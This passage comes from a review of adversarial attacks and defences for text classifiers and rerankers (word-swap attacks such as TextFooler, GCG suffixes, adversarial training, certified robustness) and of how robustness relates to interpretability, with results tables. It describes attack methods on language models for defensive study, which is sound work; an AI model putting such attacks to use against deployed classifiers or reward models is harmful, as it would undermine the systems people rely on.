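| BERT, Yelp | 96.3 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 25.4 | 11.5 | 55.9 | 57.9 |
| BERT, SNLI | 90.3 | 90.2 | 87.9 | 53.3 | 15.6 | 97.5 | 92.2 |
| RoBERTa, MR | 87.5 | 88.0 | 86.5 | 18.6 | 12.1 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 97.3 | 97.5 | 96.8 | 19.9 | 7.6 | 74.5 | 68.7 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 91.6 | 91.2 | 88.6 | 48.4 | 8.3 | 96.7 | 91.4 |

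A2T training raised clean accuracy slightly on MR and Yelp and lowered it slightly on SNLI, which has by far the most training data. This pattern resembles what Tsipras and colleagues saw with images, but the differences are at most half a point. On MR, BERT classified two more sentences correctly in a test set of about 1,000. It is safer to conclude that A2T barely reduces accuracy than that it improves it.

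The benefit depends heavily on the attack. Success rates for A2T fell by between a third and five sixths, but TextFooler still fooled the trained models on more than nine in ten texts from MR and SNLI. BERT became slightly easier for TextFooler to fool on Yelp, though the gain against TextFooler was larger on IMDB. A2T has much stricter rules for acceptable substitutes, so its training examples probably don't cover many of the swaps TextFooler can make. Protection carried over better to PSO, an attack that takes its synonyms from a different dictionary. Its success rate against BERT fell from 40.3% to 26.4% on Yelp, but only from 92.1% to 89.1% on SNLI.

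Extra data alone does not explain the gain against A2T. Yoo and Qi also trained models on a similar number of extra texts made by translating reviews into German and back. For BERT on Yelp, this lowered A2T's success rate only from 25.4% to 24.0%.

Training on A2T-MLM examples lowered clean accuracy in all six cases, by up to 3 points. Yoo and Qi attribute this to substitutions that change the meaning, such as "dull" for "charming". If the altered review is still labelled positive, the classifier learns from a wrong label. The same mistake in testing can make the classifier look robust, because ignoring the change of meaning counts as withstanding the attack. For BERT on SNLI, this training cut the success rate of the A2T-MLM attack from 77.9% to 37.1%, but some of that improvement may be wrong answers counted as right.

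A2T training had little effect on accuracy on text from another source, with one exception. BERT trained on MR scored 90.6% on Yelp reviews after ordinary training and 88.5% after A2T training. In that case, robustness to swapped words did not make the model more robust to distribution shift.

Yoo and Qi also tested the A2T-trained BERT on altered texts that had fooled the ordinary BERT. The trained model correctly classified 57.6% of the TextFooler examples from MR. But when TextFooler attacked the trained model directly, searching for new alterations that would fool it, the attack succeeded 90.6% of the time.

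### Training on shifted word vectors

A developer can avoid the search for words by altering the vectors that represent them. The classifier's loss changes smoothly with these vectors, so the developer can use its gradient to find the small shift that raises the loss most. The shifted vectors need not correspond to any real word.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, present one such method, ALUM. At each training step, it adds a tiny random shift to the word vectors and computes the gradient of the change in output. It moves the shift one step in the direction that changes the output most, and trims it to a maximum size. It then updates the model on

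loss = L(f(x), y) + α · L(f(x + δ), f(x))

where x now stands for the word vectors and δ for the shift. This is the TRADES idea applied to vectors. A training step takes about 1.5 times as long as usual.

According to Liu and colleagues, a related method called FreeLB trains the model to predict the correct label on the shifted vectors instead of keeping its output unchanged, and saves time by using the same gradient computation to update both the shift and the model. SMART, another related method, penalises changes in output, as ALUM does, but adds a computationally demanding term that keeps each update of the model small.

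Most of ALUM's published results come from models that were pretrained with it and then fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The table compares accuracy on MNLI, a standard inference dataset, with accuracy on ANLI, a deliberately difficult one.

| Model | MNLI (%) | ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 84.5 | 47.4 |
| BERT Base, longer ordinary pretraining | 85.0 | 47.8 |
| BERT Base, ALUM | 85.8 | 50.1 |
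| RoBERTa Large | 90.2 | 49.7 |
| RoBERTa Large, ALUM | 90.9 | 57.0 |

Both scores rise, so there is no trade-off here. The second row is the fairest comparison for BERT because the longer pretraining took about as much time as ALUM. RoBERTa's 7-point gain on ANLI is less certain because the ordinary model's score comes from another group's experiment, and the gain on the development set was only 4 points. Using SMART in fine-tuning as well as ALUM in pretraining added about one more point on ANLI.

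However, ANLI is a fixed set of examples, and nobody searched for new weaknesses in the ALUM models. The A2T experiments show how much such a search can matter. The shifts in pretraining were also tiny, at most 0.00001 in each coordinate, which is almost certainly far less than the distance between the vectors for "tedious" and "wearisome". Such small shifts may explain why the method doesn't reduce accuracy, but they give little reason to expect protection against word swaps.

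### Guarantees from interval bounds

Certified robustness is a proof that a model withstands every alteration in a stated set, such as all combinations of listed synonyms, not only those an attack program tries.

Interval bound propagation produces such a proof by tracking ranges instead of single numbers. For each word, it takes the smallest box that contains the vectors of the word and all its permitted synonyms. It then computes the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network could take. For example, if one input lies between 1 and 2 and another between 0 and 1, twice the first minus the second lies between 1 and 4. If the lowest possible score for the correct label exceeds the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted swap can change the answer. Training adds a loss on these worst-case scores.

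The ranges are often too wide because the calculation ignores how quantities depend on each other. If a lies between 1 and 2, interval arithmetic puts a − a between −1 and 1, although it is always zero. The excess grows with every layer, so the method may fail to prove that a robust classifier is robust. Training also pushes the network towards functions that are easy to bound, which can reduce accuracy. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) adds that these methods are hard to adapt to pretrained models because they rely on assumptions about the architecture.

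Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit how fast the output can change. Let M_j be the largest possible slope of an output with respect to input number j, and T_jk the largest possible second derivative with respect to inputs j and k. If a swap changes the input numbers by δ_j, then

change in output ≤ Σ_j M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ_j Σ_k T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|

If the total is too small to close the gap between the correct label's score and the others, the answer is safe. S-GBT adds the sum of all the bounds to the training loss, so the model learns to have gentle slopes and little curvature. An earlier method, GBM, limits only the slopes.

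Bouri and colleagues tested these methods on convolutional networks and LSTMs with GloVe vectors, not on pretrained transformers. They report accuracy under attack only for texts that the model labelled correctly before the attack. The table estimates accuracy under attack on all texts by multiplying those figures by clean accuracy, which assumes that the paper measured every method in the same way. Each cell gives two percentages, clean accuracy and then accuracy under PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. The Yahoo dataset contains questions on ten topics.

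| Model and dataset | Ordinary | Interval bounds | GBM | S-GBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 89.7 / 0.5 | 81.7 / 62.0 | 90.2 / 68.8 | 79.4 / 63.8 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 89.1 / 0.2 | 77.6 / 52.4 | 89.6 / 68.8 | 88.4 / 76.1 |
| Convolutional, Yahoo | 72.6 / 4.9 | 63.1 / 34.6 | 72.8 / 48.2 | 63.3 / 56.1 |
| LSTM, Yahoo | 74.7 / 9.1 | 54.3 / 25.7 | 73.0 / 48.9 | 66.4 / 58.4 |

Interval bounds lower clean accuracy by 8 to 20 points. GBM lowers it by at most 2 points and is more accurate under attack in every row. S-GBT is more robust than GBM in three of the four rows, but it loses 8 to 10 points of clean accuracy on Yahoo. For the convolutional network on IMDB, S-GBT is less accurate than GBM both on clean text and under attack. The figures for accuracy under attack come from attack programs, so they are not guarantees, although the paper describes its gains as certified robust accuracy.

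### Guarantees from random swaps

Random smoothing works with any classifier, including a pretrained one. SAFER, a smoothing method for text, makes many copies of the input, replaces words in each copy with random synonyms, and averages the classifier's outputs. Suppose the average output for a review is "negative" by a wide margin. An attacker who swaps "tedious" for "wearisome" changes the random copies only slightly, because the two words share many synonyms. If the attacker's swaps cannot shift the average enough to close the margin, the label is guaranteed not to change. SAFER estimates the average from a sample of copies, so this guarantee holds with a stated probability. Each prediction also requires many runs of the classifier.

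Bao and colleagues compared SAFER with ordinary adversarial training, DISP and their own method, ADFAR, as defences for BERT. DISP uses one extra network to find suspicious words and another to replace them. ADFAR trains BERT to detect altered texts as well as to classify, and replaces words with common synonyms only in the texts it flags. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under TextFooler, in percent.

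| Defence | MR | IMDB | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 / 16.9 | 92.4 / 12.4 | 84.0 / 11.3 |
| Adversarial training | 85.6 / 34.6 | 92.2 / 34.2 | 82.3 / 33.4 |
| DISP | 82.0 / 42.2 | 91.7 / 82.0 | 76.3 / 35.1 |
| SAFER | 79.0 / 55.4 | 91.3 / 88.1 | 82.1 / 54.7 |
| ADFAR | 86.6 / 66.0 | 92.8 / 89.2 | 82.6 / 67.8 |

SAFER lowers accuracy by between 1 point (on IMDB) and 7 points (on MR). ADFAR avoids most of this loss because it changes only texts that look suspicious, though it still loses 1.4 points on MNLI.

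These results may overstate how robust the two randomised defences are. TextFooler chooses each word swap by comparing the classifier's outputs before and after the swap, and random replacements make those comparisons unreliable. Bao and colleagues say that confusing the attack this way is a goal of their design. An attacker who submitted each text several times and averaged the outputs could remove much of the noise. ADFAR's detector also learns from examples generated by an attack program, for which Bao and colleagues suggest TextFooler, so it may miss texts altered by other methods.

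### Defences against one attack and tests with another

Tamber and colleagues measured how well training text-scoring models against one attack protects them against others. The table gives attack success rates for one of these models, a reranker, which orders search results by relevance, after different kinds of training. Scrambling makes random edits to characters and words, and HotFlip uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. Either attack succeeds if it lifts an irrelevant passage to first place. The insertion test adds an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage, and the attack succeeds if the passage's score rises. The last column gives a standard measure of ranking quality on ordinary searches.

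| Training | Scrambling | HotFlip | Inserted sentence | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 97.9% | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Against scrambling | 75.6% | 95.2% | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| Against HotFlip | 85.2% | 88.3% | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| On shifted word vectors | 91.1% | 97.6% | 20.1% | 62.2 |
| Against inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 0.2% | 61.9 |
| Four methods combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 0.3% | 62.4 |

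Training against edits to words and characters did not protect against inserted sentences, and training against insertions did not protect against edits. Training on shifted vectors improved ranking quality but barely reduced any attack's success, which fits the doubts about ALUM's robustness. None of the methods lowered ranking quality, so a developer who checked only that and a single attack would see no drawback and miss the model's weakness to other attacks.

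The combined training closed the gap for insertions and gave some protection against edit attacks, though the method designed for each edit attack protected against it better. Edit attacks still had high success rates, partly because the attacker had a large search budget, but the combined training more than doubled the average number of steps that a scrambling or HotFlip attack needed.

Transfer between attacks also depends on the type of model. For reward models, which score chatbot answers, training against inserted text did help against edits, lowering the success rate of scrambling from 93.3% to 85.0%. The study did not test classifiers, so its exact figures may not apply to them, but the distraction examples in AdvGLUE show that inserted sentences threaten classifiers too.

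### The balance of computing power

Howe and colleagues studied what happens when attackers and defenders can both use more compute. They trained their already fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers further, in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples by using GCG to add ten tokens to the end of each, and put the results in a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data.

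On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. The attack in this experiment only adds text, and the group checked that the original labels remain valid, so the training set does not contain the kind of wrong labels that hurt A2T-MLM.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and therefore fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round takes more computing power on a larger model, enough that the total was higher. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power may therefore get more robustness from a small model, although a large one gets more from a limited number of examples.

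The protection carried over to some changes in the attack. Models of every size trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that adds 25 tokens without using gradients. When the attacker put the tokens nine tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model was reliably protected. The group ran that last test only once per model because it took a lot of computation, but the result suggests that the protection the models learned depended partly on where the attack appeared.

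To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues asked how much computing power an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results for each model size follow roughly a straight line:

log(attack compute) = s · log(training compute) + c

At every model size studied, the slope s was below 1, so each time the defender doubles their computing power, the attacker can keep up by less than doubling theirs. If s were 0.5, the attacker would need only twice the computing power after the defender had quadrupled theirs. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

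Attacks do not necessarily take less compute overall, because the defender trains the model once, while GCG has to run again for every text. Larger models also shifted the whole line in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues extrapolate that, if this continued, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. They also suggest that finding training examples with less compute, such as by altering a model's internal vectors instead of searching for tokens, could improve the slope for the defender.

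## What training against attacks does to explanations

Adversarial training might make a classifier easier to explain as well as harder to fool. A model that keeps its answer after small changes to the input cannot depend on many weak cues, because an attacker could change the answer by shifting them all slightly. It should therefore rely on fewer features that mean more to people. In the data that Tsipras and colleagues describe, a classifier that withstands the attack has to use the one strong feature and ignore the weak ones, so a full explanation of it would include only that feature.

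In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trace the idea that adversarial training makes models more interpretable to studies of images, in which adversarially trained networks learned features that were easier to interpret and closer to human perception. Text may behave differently, because a classifier can resist a swap of "tedious" for "wearisome" by learning that the two words mean the same, while still relying on all its other cues.

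### Word rankings after A2T training

Yoo and Qi tested the idea on their A2T-trained classifiers. They used LIME to rank the words in 1,000 test texts per dataset, then computed AOPC, the average fall in the model's confidence as they removed up to ten of the top-ranked words. The table gives AOPC in percentage points. The last two rows show methods that add training text without attacking the model.

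| Training | BERT, IMDB | BERT, MR | BERT, Yelp | RoBERTa, IMDB | RoBERTa, MR | RoBERTa, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| A2T | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |
| A2T-MLM | 9.12 | 32.17 | 11.14 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −1.13 |
| SSMBA | 7.21 | 32.21 | 10.94 | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.43 |
| Back-translation | 6.02 | 0.39 | 11.10 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −1.06 |

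A2T raised BERT's score on all three datasets, but only the 3-point gain on IMDB stands out. On Yelp, A2T raised the score by 0.4 points, while SSMBA and back-translation each lowered it by more than 1.5 points. Edin and colleagues' objection to comparing AOPC between models also applies here. If A2T training led BERT to use fewer words, AOPC could rise even though LIME ranked those words no more accurately. That would support the first half of the hypothesis but would not show that the explanations had become more faithful.

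RoBERTa's scores are close to zero or negative whatever the training. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT, but a failure of the measurement is more likely. RoBERTa classifies MR sentences accurately, and TextFooler can flip nearly all of its correct answers by swapping words, so its answers clearly depend on the words. Yet deleting ten words, about half of an MR sentence, hardly changed its confidence, even though ten words chosen at random would usually include some that matter. The back-translation BERT has the same problem on MR, where it scores 0.39 while every other BERT scores above 32. Its accuracy is normal, at 85.7%, and A2T fools it about as often as it fools the ordinary BERT. Nothing about the model seems to explain its low score, so the experiment may have deleted words or read the confidence incorrectly.

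### The same answer for the same reasons

Ordinary adversarial training rewards a correct answer regardless of what the classifier based it on. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022) illustrates the risk with a model that labels a film review positive because of the word "clever". When a synonym replaces "clever", the model still answers "positive", but now because of the neutral word "cinema". An attack on a negative review then succeeds because the model again relies on "cinema".

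Their method, FLAT, gives each word in the vocabulary an importance score φ between 0 and 1, which is the same in every text. During training, a random mask lets each word through to the classifier with probability φ. When the finished classifier runs, it multiplies each word's vector by φ instead. The objective has two parts:

loss = L_pred + γ · Σ |φ(w) − φ(w′)|

L_pred is the usual loss on the original and altered texts after masking, plus a term that rewards randomness in the masks. That term holds the scores of most words near 0.5, so only a few words that the task depends on rise towards 1. The second part adds γ times the gap between the scores of each word w that the attack replaced and its replacement w′. If "tedious" scores 0.9 and "wearisome" 0.5, the pair adds 0.4γ to the loss, which pushes the two scores together. As in A2T training, the attack runs again on the updated model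 before each new round.

Two words with equal φ can still affect the classifier differently, so Chen and Ji checked the result with integrated gradients and LIME. They compared the word rankings for each original text and its altered version using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows results for BERT when TextFooler supplied both the training examples and the test attack. The tau figures come from integrated gradients. AG contains news articles and TREC contains questions, both sorted by topic.

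| Measure and training | SST-2 | IMDB | AG | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%), ordinary | 91.3 | 91.7 | 93.6 | 97.4 |
| Clean accuracy (%), adversarial | 91.4 | 92.5 | 90.3 | 96.0 |
| Clean accuracy (%), FLAT | 91.5 | 92.8 | 94.1 | 96.2 |
| After-attack accuracy (%), ordinary | 4.7 | 3.8 | 11.8 | 37.6 |
| After-attack accuracy (%), adversarial | 5.6 | 23.3 | 30.7 | 40.0 |
| After-attack accuracy (%), FLAT | 12.4 | 28.4 | 32.3 | 55.0 |
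| Kendall's tau, ordinary | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Kendall's tau, adversarial | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Kendall's tau, FLAT | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

On AG, ordinary adversarial training more than doubled accuracy under attack but made the explanations much less consistent. Across BERT and DeBERTa, with two attacks and four datasets, it lowered tau in nine of sixteen comparisons and raised it in four. FLAT had a higher tau than both alternatives in all sixteen, and in all sixteen comparisons for two older kinds of network. It also had the highest accuracy under attack every time. In the table, it lost clean accuracy only on TREC, by 1.2 points, or six questions out of 500.

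Some of FLAT's smaller advantages may be due to chance. Without its two special terms, FLAT is almost the same as ordinary adversarial training, yet on SST-2 an LSTM trained this way kept 8.4% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 12.4% for the ordinary version. This 4-point difference between nearly identical methods makes FLAT's 1.6-point lead on AG look uncertain. With both terms, the LSTM reached 17.8%, and removing either one lowered its accuracy to 10% or less.

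BERT trained on TextFooler's examples gained little against six other attacks on SST-2. FLAT's accuracy was 2 to 6 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning's, and it was only 5.3% under an attack called Clare. The tau results measure consistency, not faithfulness.

### REGEX and the faithfulness of word scores

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, tested faithfulness more directly. Their method, REGEX, adds three terms to the loss when fine-tuning BERT:

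- A penalty on changes in the output when the word vectors shift slightly, much as in ALUM.
- A penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the word vectors, so that no small change to the input can affect the loss much.
- A term for explanation-guided training. The program computes integrated-gradients scores, masks the 15% of words that score lowest, and pushes the model's attention on both the full and the masked text towards those scores.

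Training takes 2.1 times as long as usual, but running the classifier takes no longer. The paper scores comprehensiveness and sufficiency so that higher is better for both. Sufficiency is 0 for an empty text and 1 for a selection of words that leaves the model as confident as it is with the full text.

Each table cell shows the score after ordinary fine-tuning, then the score after REGEX. The instrument reviews come from Amazon. DeepLift scores words by comparing the network's activity with its activity on a reference input, and scaled attention multiplies attention weights by their gradients.

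| Word scores | IMDB, sufficiency | IMDB, comprehensiveness | Instruments, sufficiency | Instruments, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.16 / 0.52 | 0.26 / 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.36 / 0.53 | 0.24 / 0.32 | 0.17 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.19 |
| DeepLift | 0.36 / 0.80 | 0.25 / 0.62 | 0.21 / 0.82 | 0.29 / 0.56 |
| Scaled attention | 0.55 / 0.82 | 0.48 / 0.71 | 0.34 / 0.82 | 0.52 / 0.58 |

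On IMDB, every real attribution method improved while random scores barely changed, which is good evidence that the rankings became more faithful. The random comparison is also needed to interpret the results on instrument reviews, where sufficiency more than tripled for both integrated gradients and randomly chosen words. REGEX had mostly made the classifier confident on any handful of words. Integrated gradients' lead over random scores grew only from 0.01 to 0.06, and the method's comprehensiveness fell. DeepLift and scaled attention rose well above random scores on both datasets, so the benefit depends on which method the user reads.

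Across six datasets, REGEX changed F1 on text from the training source by −0.8 to +1.8 points. On text from another source, F1 fell in nine of twelve tests, by up to 3.6 points, and rose in three. Making explanations more faithful may therefore slightly reduce robustness to distribution shift. The evidence on attacks is limited. On 400 IMDB reviews, an attack that swaps names and expands or contracts phrases succeeded 3.2% of the time against REGEX and 11.7% against ordinary BERT, but Li and colleagues did not report a test with synonym swaps.

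They also repeated Zafar and colleagues' test of retraining a classifier from different random weights. REGEX raised the average overlap between the quarter of words ranked highest by scaled attention in each run from about 36% to 49% for BERT, and from 40% to 54% for RoBERTa Large. Without REGEX, RoBERTa's explanations were slightly more repeatable than BERT's, whereas Zafar and colleagues, using integrated gradients, found RoBERTa's less repeatable than DistilBERT's. Whether RoBERTa is harder to interpret seems to depend on the attribution method and the size of the model.

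### Removing one robustness method at a time

Li and colleagues tested which parts of REGEX matter by switching them off in turn on SST, a set of film-review sentences. All four versions below keep the explanation-guided term.

| Robustness methods | Sufficiency, random | Sufficiency, integrated gradients | Sufficiency, DeepLift | Comprehensiveness, integrated gradients | Comprehensiveness, DeepLift |
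|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty only | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Shifted vectors only | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

Using either robustness method alone gave lower sufficiency than using neither, although comprehensiveness rose. This held for all five attribution methods, except for a tie with scaled attention. Li and colleagues suggest that the two robustness methods interact, that the results vary by chance, and that sufficiency suffers because shortened texts are unlike those the model was trained on.

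The random column supports the last of these explanations. Sufficiency for random words also fell, from 0.38 to 0.27 or 0.23, so the classifier became less confident on any short selection. The lead of integrated gradients over random words rose from 0.04 with neither method to 0.06 with the gradient penalty and 0.17 with shifted vectors. Neither robustness method, used alone, therefore seems to have made the rankings worse. The experiment covers one small dataset, so it cannot settle how the methods interact.

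F1 on SST fell more clearly when the model was trained with both robustness methods but without the explanation-guided term. It averaged 85.2, compared with 89.7 for the full method and 90.1 for ordinary BERT, and varied a good deal between runs.

### Robust answers without robust explanations

FLAT and REGEX improve both robustness and explanations, but each has a term designed to improve the explanations, so their results do not show that one improvement causes the other. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in image classifiers in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*

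Their explanation attack makes tiny changes to an image until its explanation resembles that of a different target image. They measure explanation robustness by the distance that remains between the two explanations after the attack. When they trained a small convolutional network with TRADES and raised the weight on robustness, accuracy under an ordinary attack rose from 0% to 34.9% and the remaining distance nearly doubled, so the two kinds of robustness appear to be linked.

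They then added a new term to adversarial training:

extra loss = λ · ‖I(x + ζ) − I(x)‖²

Here, I is the explanation and ζ is random noise. A positive λ keeps explanations steady under noise, and a negative λ makes them vary more. All networks in the table classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Distances are in units of 10⁻⁷, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Network and training | Accuracy under attack | Distance before explanation attack | Distance after | Share removed |
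|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 0.0% | 10.4 | 6.2 | 40% |
| Convolutional, adversarial | 35.1% | 16.9 | 6.9 | 59% |
| Convolutional, positive λ | 35.3% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 64% |
| Convolutional, negative λ | 34.9% | 19.0 | 7.6 | 60% |
| ResNet18, ordinary | 0.0% | 14.0 | 6.1 | 56% |
| ResNet18, adversarial | 29.1% | 32.0 | 21.9 | 32% |
| ResNet18, positive λ | 29.7% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
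| ResNet18, negative λ | 29.3% | 70.2 | 36.3 | 48% |

The three adversarially trained convolutional networks have almost the same accuracy under attack, but the remaining distance varies sixfold between them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not strongly correlated.

Their measure is questionable because the distances already differed before the attack. With a positive λ, the explanations of different images were close together from the start, so a small remaining distance is weak evidence of how well the attack worked. An alternative measure is the share of the distance that the attack removed, which is about 60% for all three networks, but it gives no more support for a link. Adversarial training raised this share from 40% to 59% in the convolutional network, making explanations easier to manipulate, but lowered it from 56% to 32% in ResNet18, making them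 harder to manipulate.

Ordinary adversarial training had a similar effect for text, making BERT's answers on AG more robust and its explanations less consistent. A developer who needs stable explanations should measure their stability separately from the robustness of the answers.

### Superposition

One theory is that robustness and interpretability might be connected through how a network stores what it has learned. The activity of a layer with n units is a list of n numbers, which can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. A feature, such as "the text is sarcastic", corresponds to a direction in that space. At most n directions can all be at right angles to one another, but a network can store more than n features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most inputs, so overlapping features seldom occur together.

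The cost is interference. If v_i is the direction of feature i, at length 1, and a_i is how strongly the feature is present, the network reads feature j as

reading of j = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_i · v_j)

An attacker can exploit the sum by changing many features slightly. If 100 features each overlap with j by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading, even though j is absent. Superposition also makes networks hard to interpret, because one unit takes part in many unrelated features. If adversarial training reduced superposition, the network should become more robust and easier to interpret. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that this would also force a trade-off with accuracy, since storing fewer features leaves the network with less capacity.

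They tested the theory on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18 models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructed the network's activity. Reconstruction was better for more robust models, which suggests that those models had less superposition. They had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether robustness changed too.

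*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same kind of toy network to test which features disappear. The data had 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the strong ones 30 times larger. At all four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The hypothesis about fewer features predicts this result, but the set-up almost guarantees it. The weak features never exceeded 0.2, while the attack could shift the input by roughly 1, enough to mask any of them. In real text, weak cues are not so clearly separated from strong ones.

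Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. In small networks, they calculated the best attack from the overlaps between class directions, and a search program found nearly identical attacks. When the network had enough dimensions for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. They then trained vision transformers, which apply an architecture like BERT's to images, on CIFAR-10's ten classes. With two dimensions before the classification head, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition can cause vulnerability but is not the only cause, and they leave the effect of adversarial training to later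 work.

That result applies only loosely to a sentiment classifier. BERT has 768 dimensions for two labels, so its classification head can represent them without overlap. Any harmful interference would have to arise in the layers below.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer's activity into features and let p_i be feature i's share of the total. The effective number of features is then

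F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

and superposition is F divided by the number of units. Four equally active features in a two-unit layer give F = 4 and a superposition of 2. On toy networks where the true value was known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

Bereska and colleagues used training against attacks on small fully connected and convolutional networks, with MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images as data, and on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. The number of effective features rose to as much as double with two classes and fell by as much as 60% with ten. Networks with only 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In the full-width ResNet-18, early layers lost features and deep layers gained many. Gorton and Lewis saw a different result in ResNet18, but they used ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and Bereska and colleagues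 would expect a reduction on a harder task. The two groups also measured superposition differently.

None of these four studies trained a language model against attacks. Bereska and colleagues measured superposition in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, but only in its released form. If their pattern carried over to text, a large pretrained model sorting text into two labels would resemble their cases of easy tasks and ample capacity. Adversarial training might then add features instead of removing them, contrary to the hypothesis from image models.

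## Building interpretability into the model and what it costs

Adversarial training does not reliably make a classifier easier to explain. A developer can instead restrict the model's form so that the explanation is a step in calculating the answer. This restriction may lower accuracy, whereas explanations produced after training do not affect it.

### Why a restriction may or may not lower accuracy

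The argument for expecting a cost is short. The interpretable models are a subset of all the models a developer could train, so

lowest error among all models ≤ lowest error among interpretable models

Restricting a model to make it interpretable can raise its lowest achievable error or leave it unchanged, but never reduce it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this expected loss of capability as a long-standing concern.

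Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that the loss is often negligible in practice. The argument rests on the Rashomon set:

Rashomon set = all models with error ≤ lowest error + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. With limited data, many quite different models tend to fit almost equally well. The larger this set is, the more likely it is to include an interpretable model.

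This makes it plausible that a good interpretable model exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. Rudin's case is also strongest for tables whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. With text, the developer first has to turn words into meaningful quantities, which may reduce accuracy.

### Selecting a passage first

In a select-then-predict model, a selector marks some of the words or sentences in a text, and a classifier receives only those. If the selector selects only "tedious film" from a review, the classifier makes its prediction from those two words.

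Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, proposed a version called FRESH that trains the parts separately:

1. Fine-tune an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Score the words of each text, for example by attention or gradients, and keep the highest-scoring ones.
3. Train a new classifier on the kept words alone.

The scores in step 2 may misrepresent the first classifier, but this matters little because the new classifier makes the final decision and receives only the kept words. Li and colleagues, who developed REGEX, report that models of this kind performed about as well as ordinary ones when REGEX supplied the words.

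Other designs train both parts together. One of them, VIB, minimises

loss = −log p(y | selected text) + β · KL(p(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where z records which parts of the text x the selector keeps. The second term holds the selection close to a preset share of the text, and β sets how strictly.

The selected passage shows all of the classifier's input, but not why the selector chose it. A selector trained jointly with the classifier could encode the label in its choice of words, for example by selecting "film" in negative reviews and "leads" in positive ones. The classifier would then be accurate, but the selected words would not explain what made a review negative or positive.

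### Whether selection keeps out an attacker's text

A good selector might leave out a misleading sentence that an attacker adds. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* with VIB and SPECTRA, a second jointly trained design. Both used one BERT to select text and another to classify it. Without querying the model, the attack added a sentence resembling the relevant evidence to the start or end of the text, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive beer review.

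Each cell in the table gives the score on clean text, then the score under attack. The model checks a claim against a passage in FEVER, answers yes-or-no questions about a passage in MultiRC, and finds the answer to a question within a passage in SQuAD. SQuAD scores are F1, and the others are accuracy. The last row shows VIB trained on passages that people had marked as evidence.

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD | Beer reviews | Hotel reviews |
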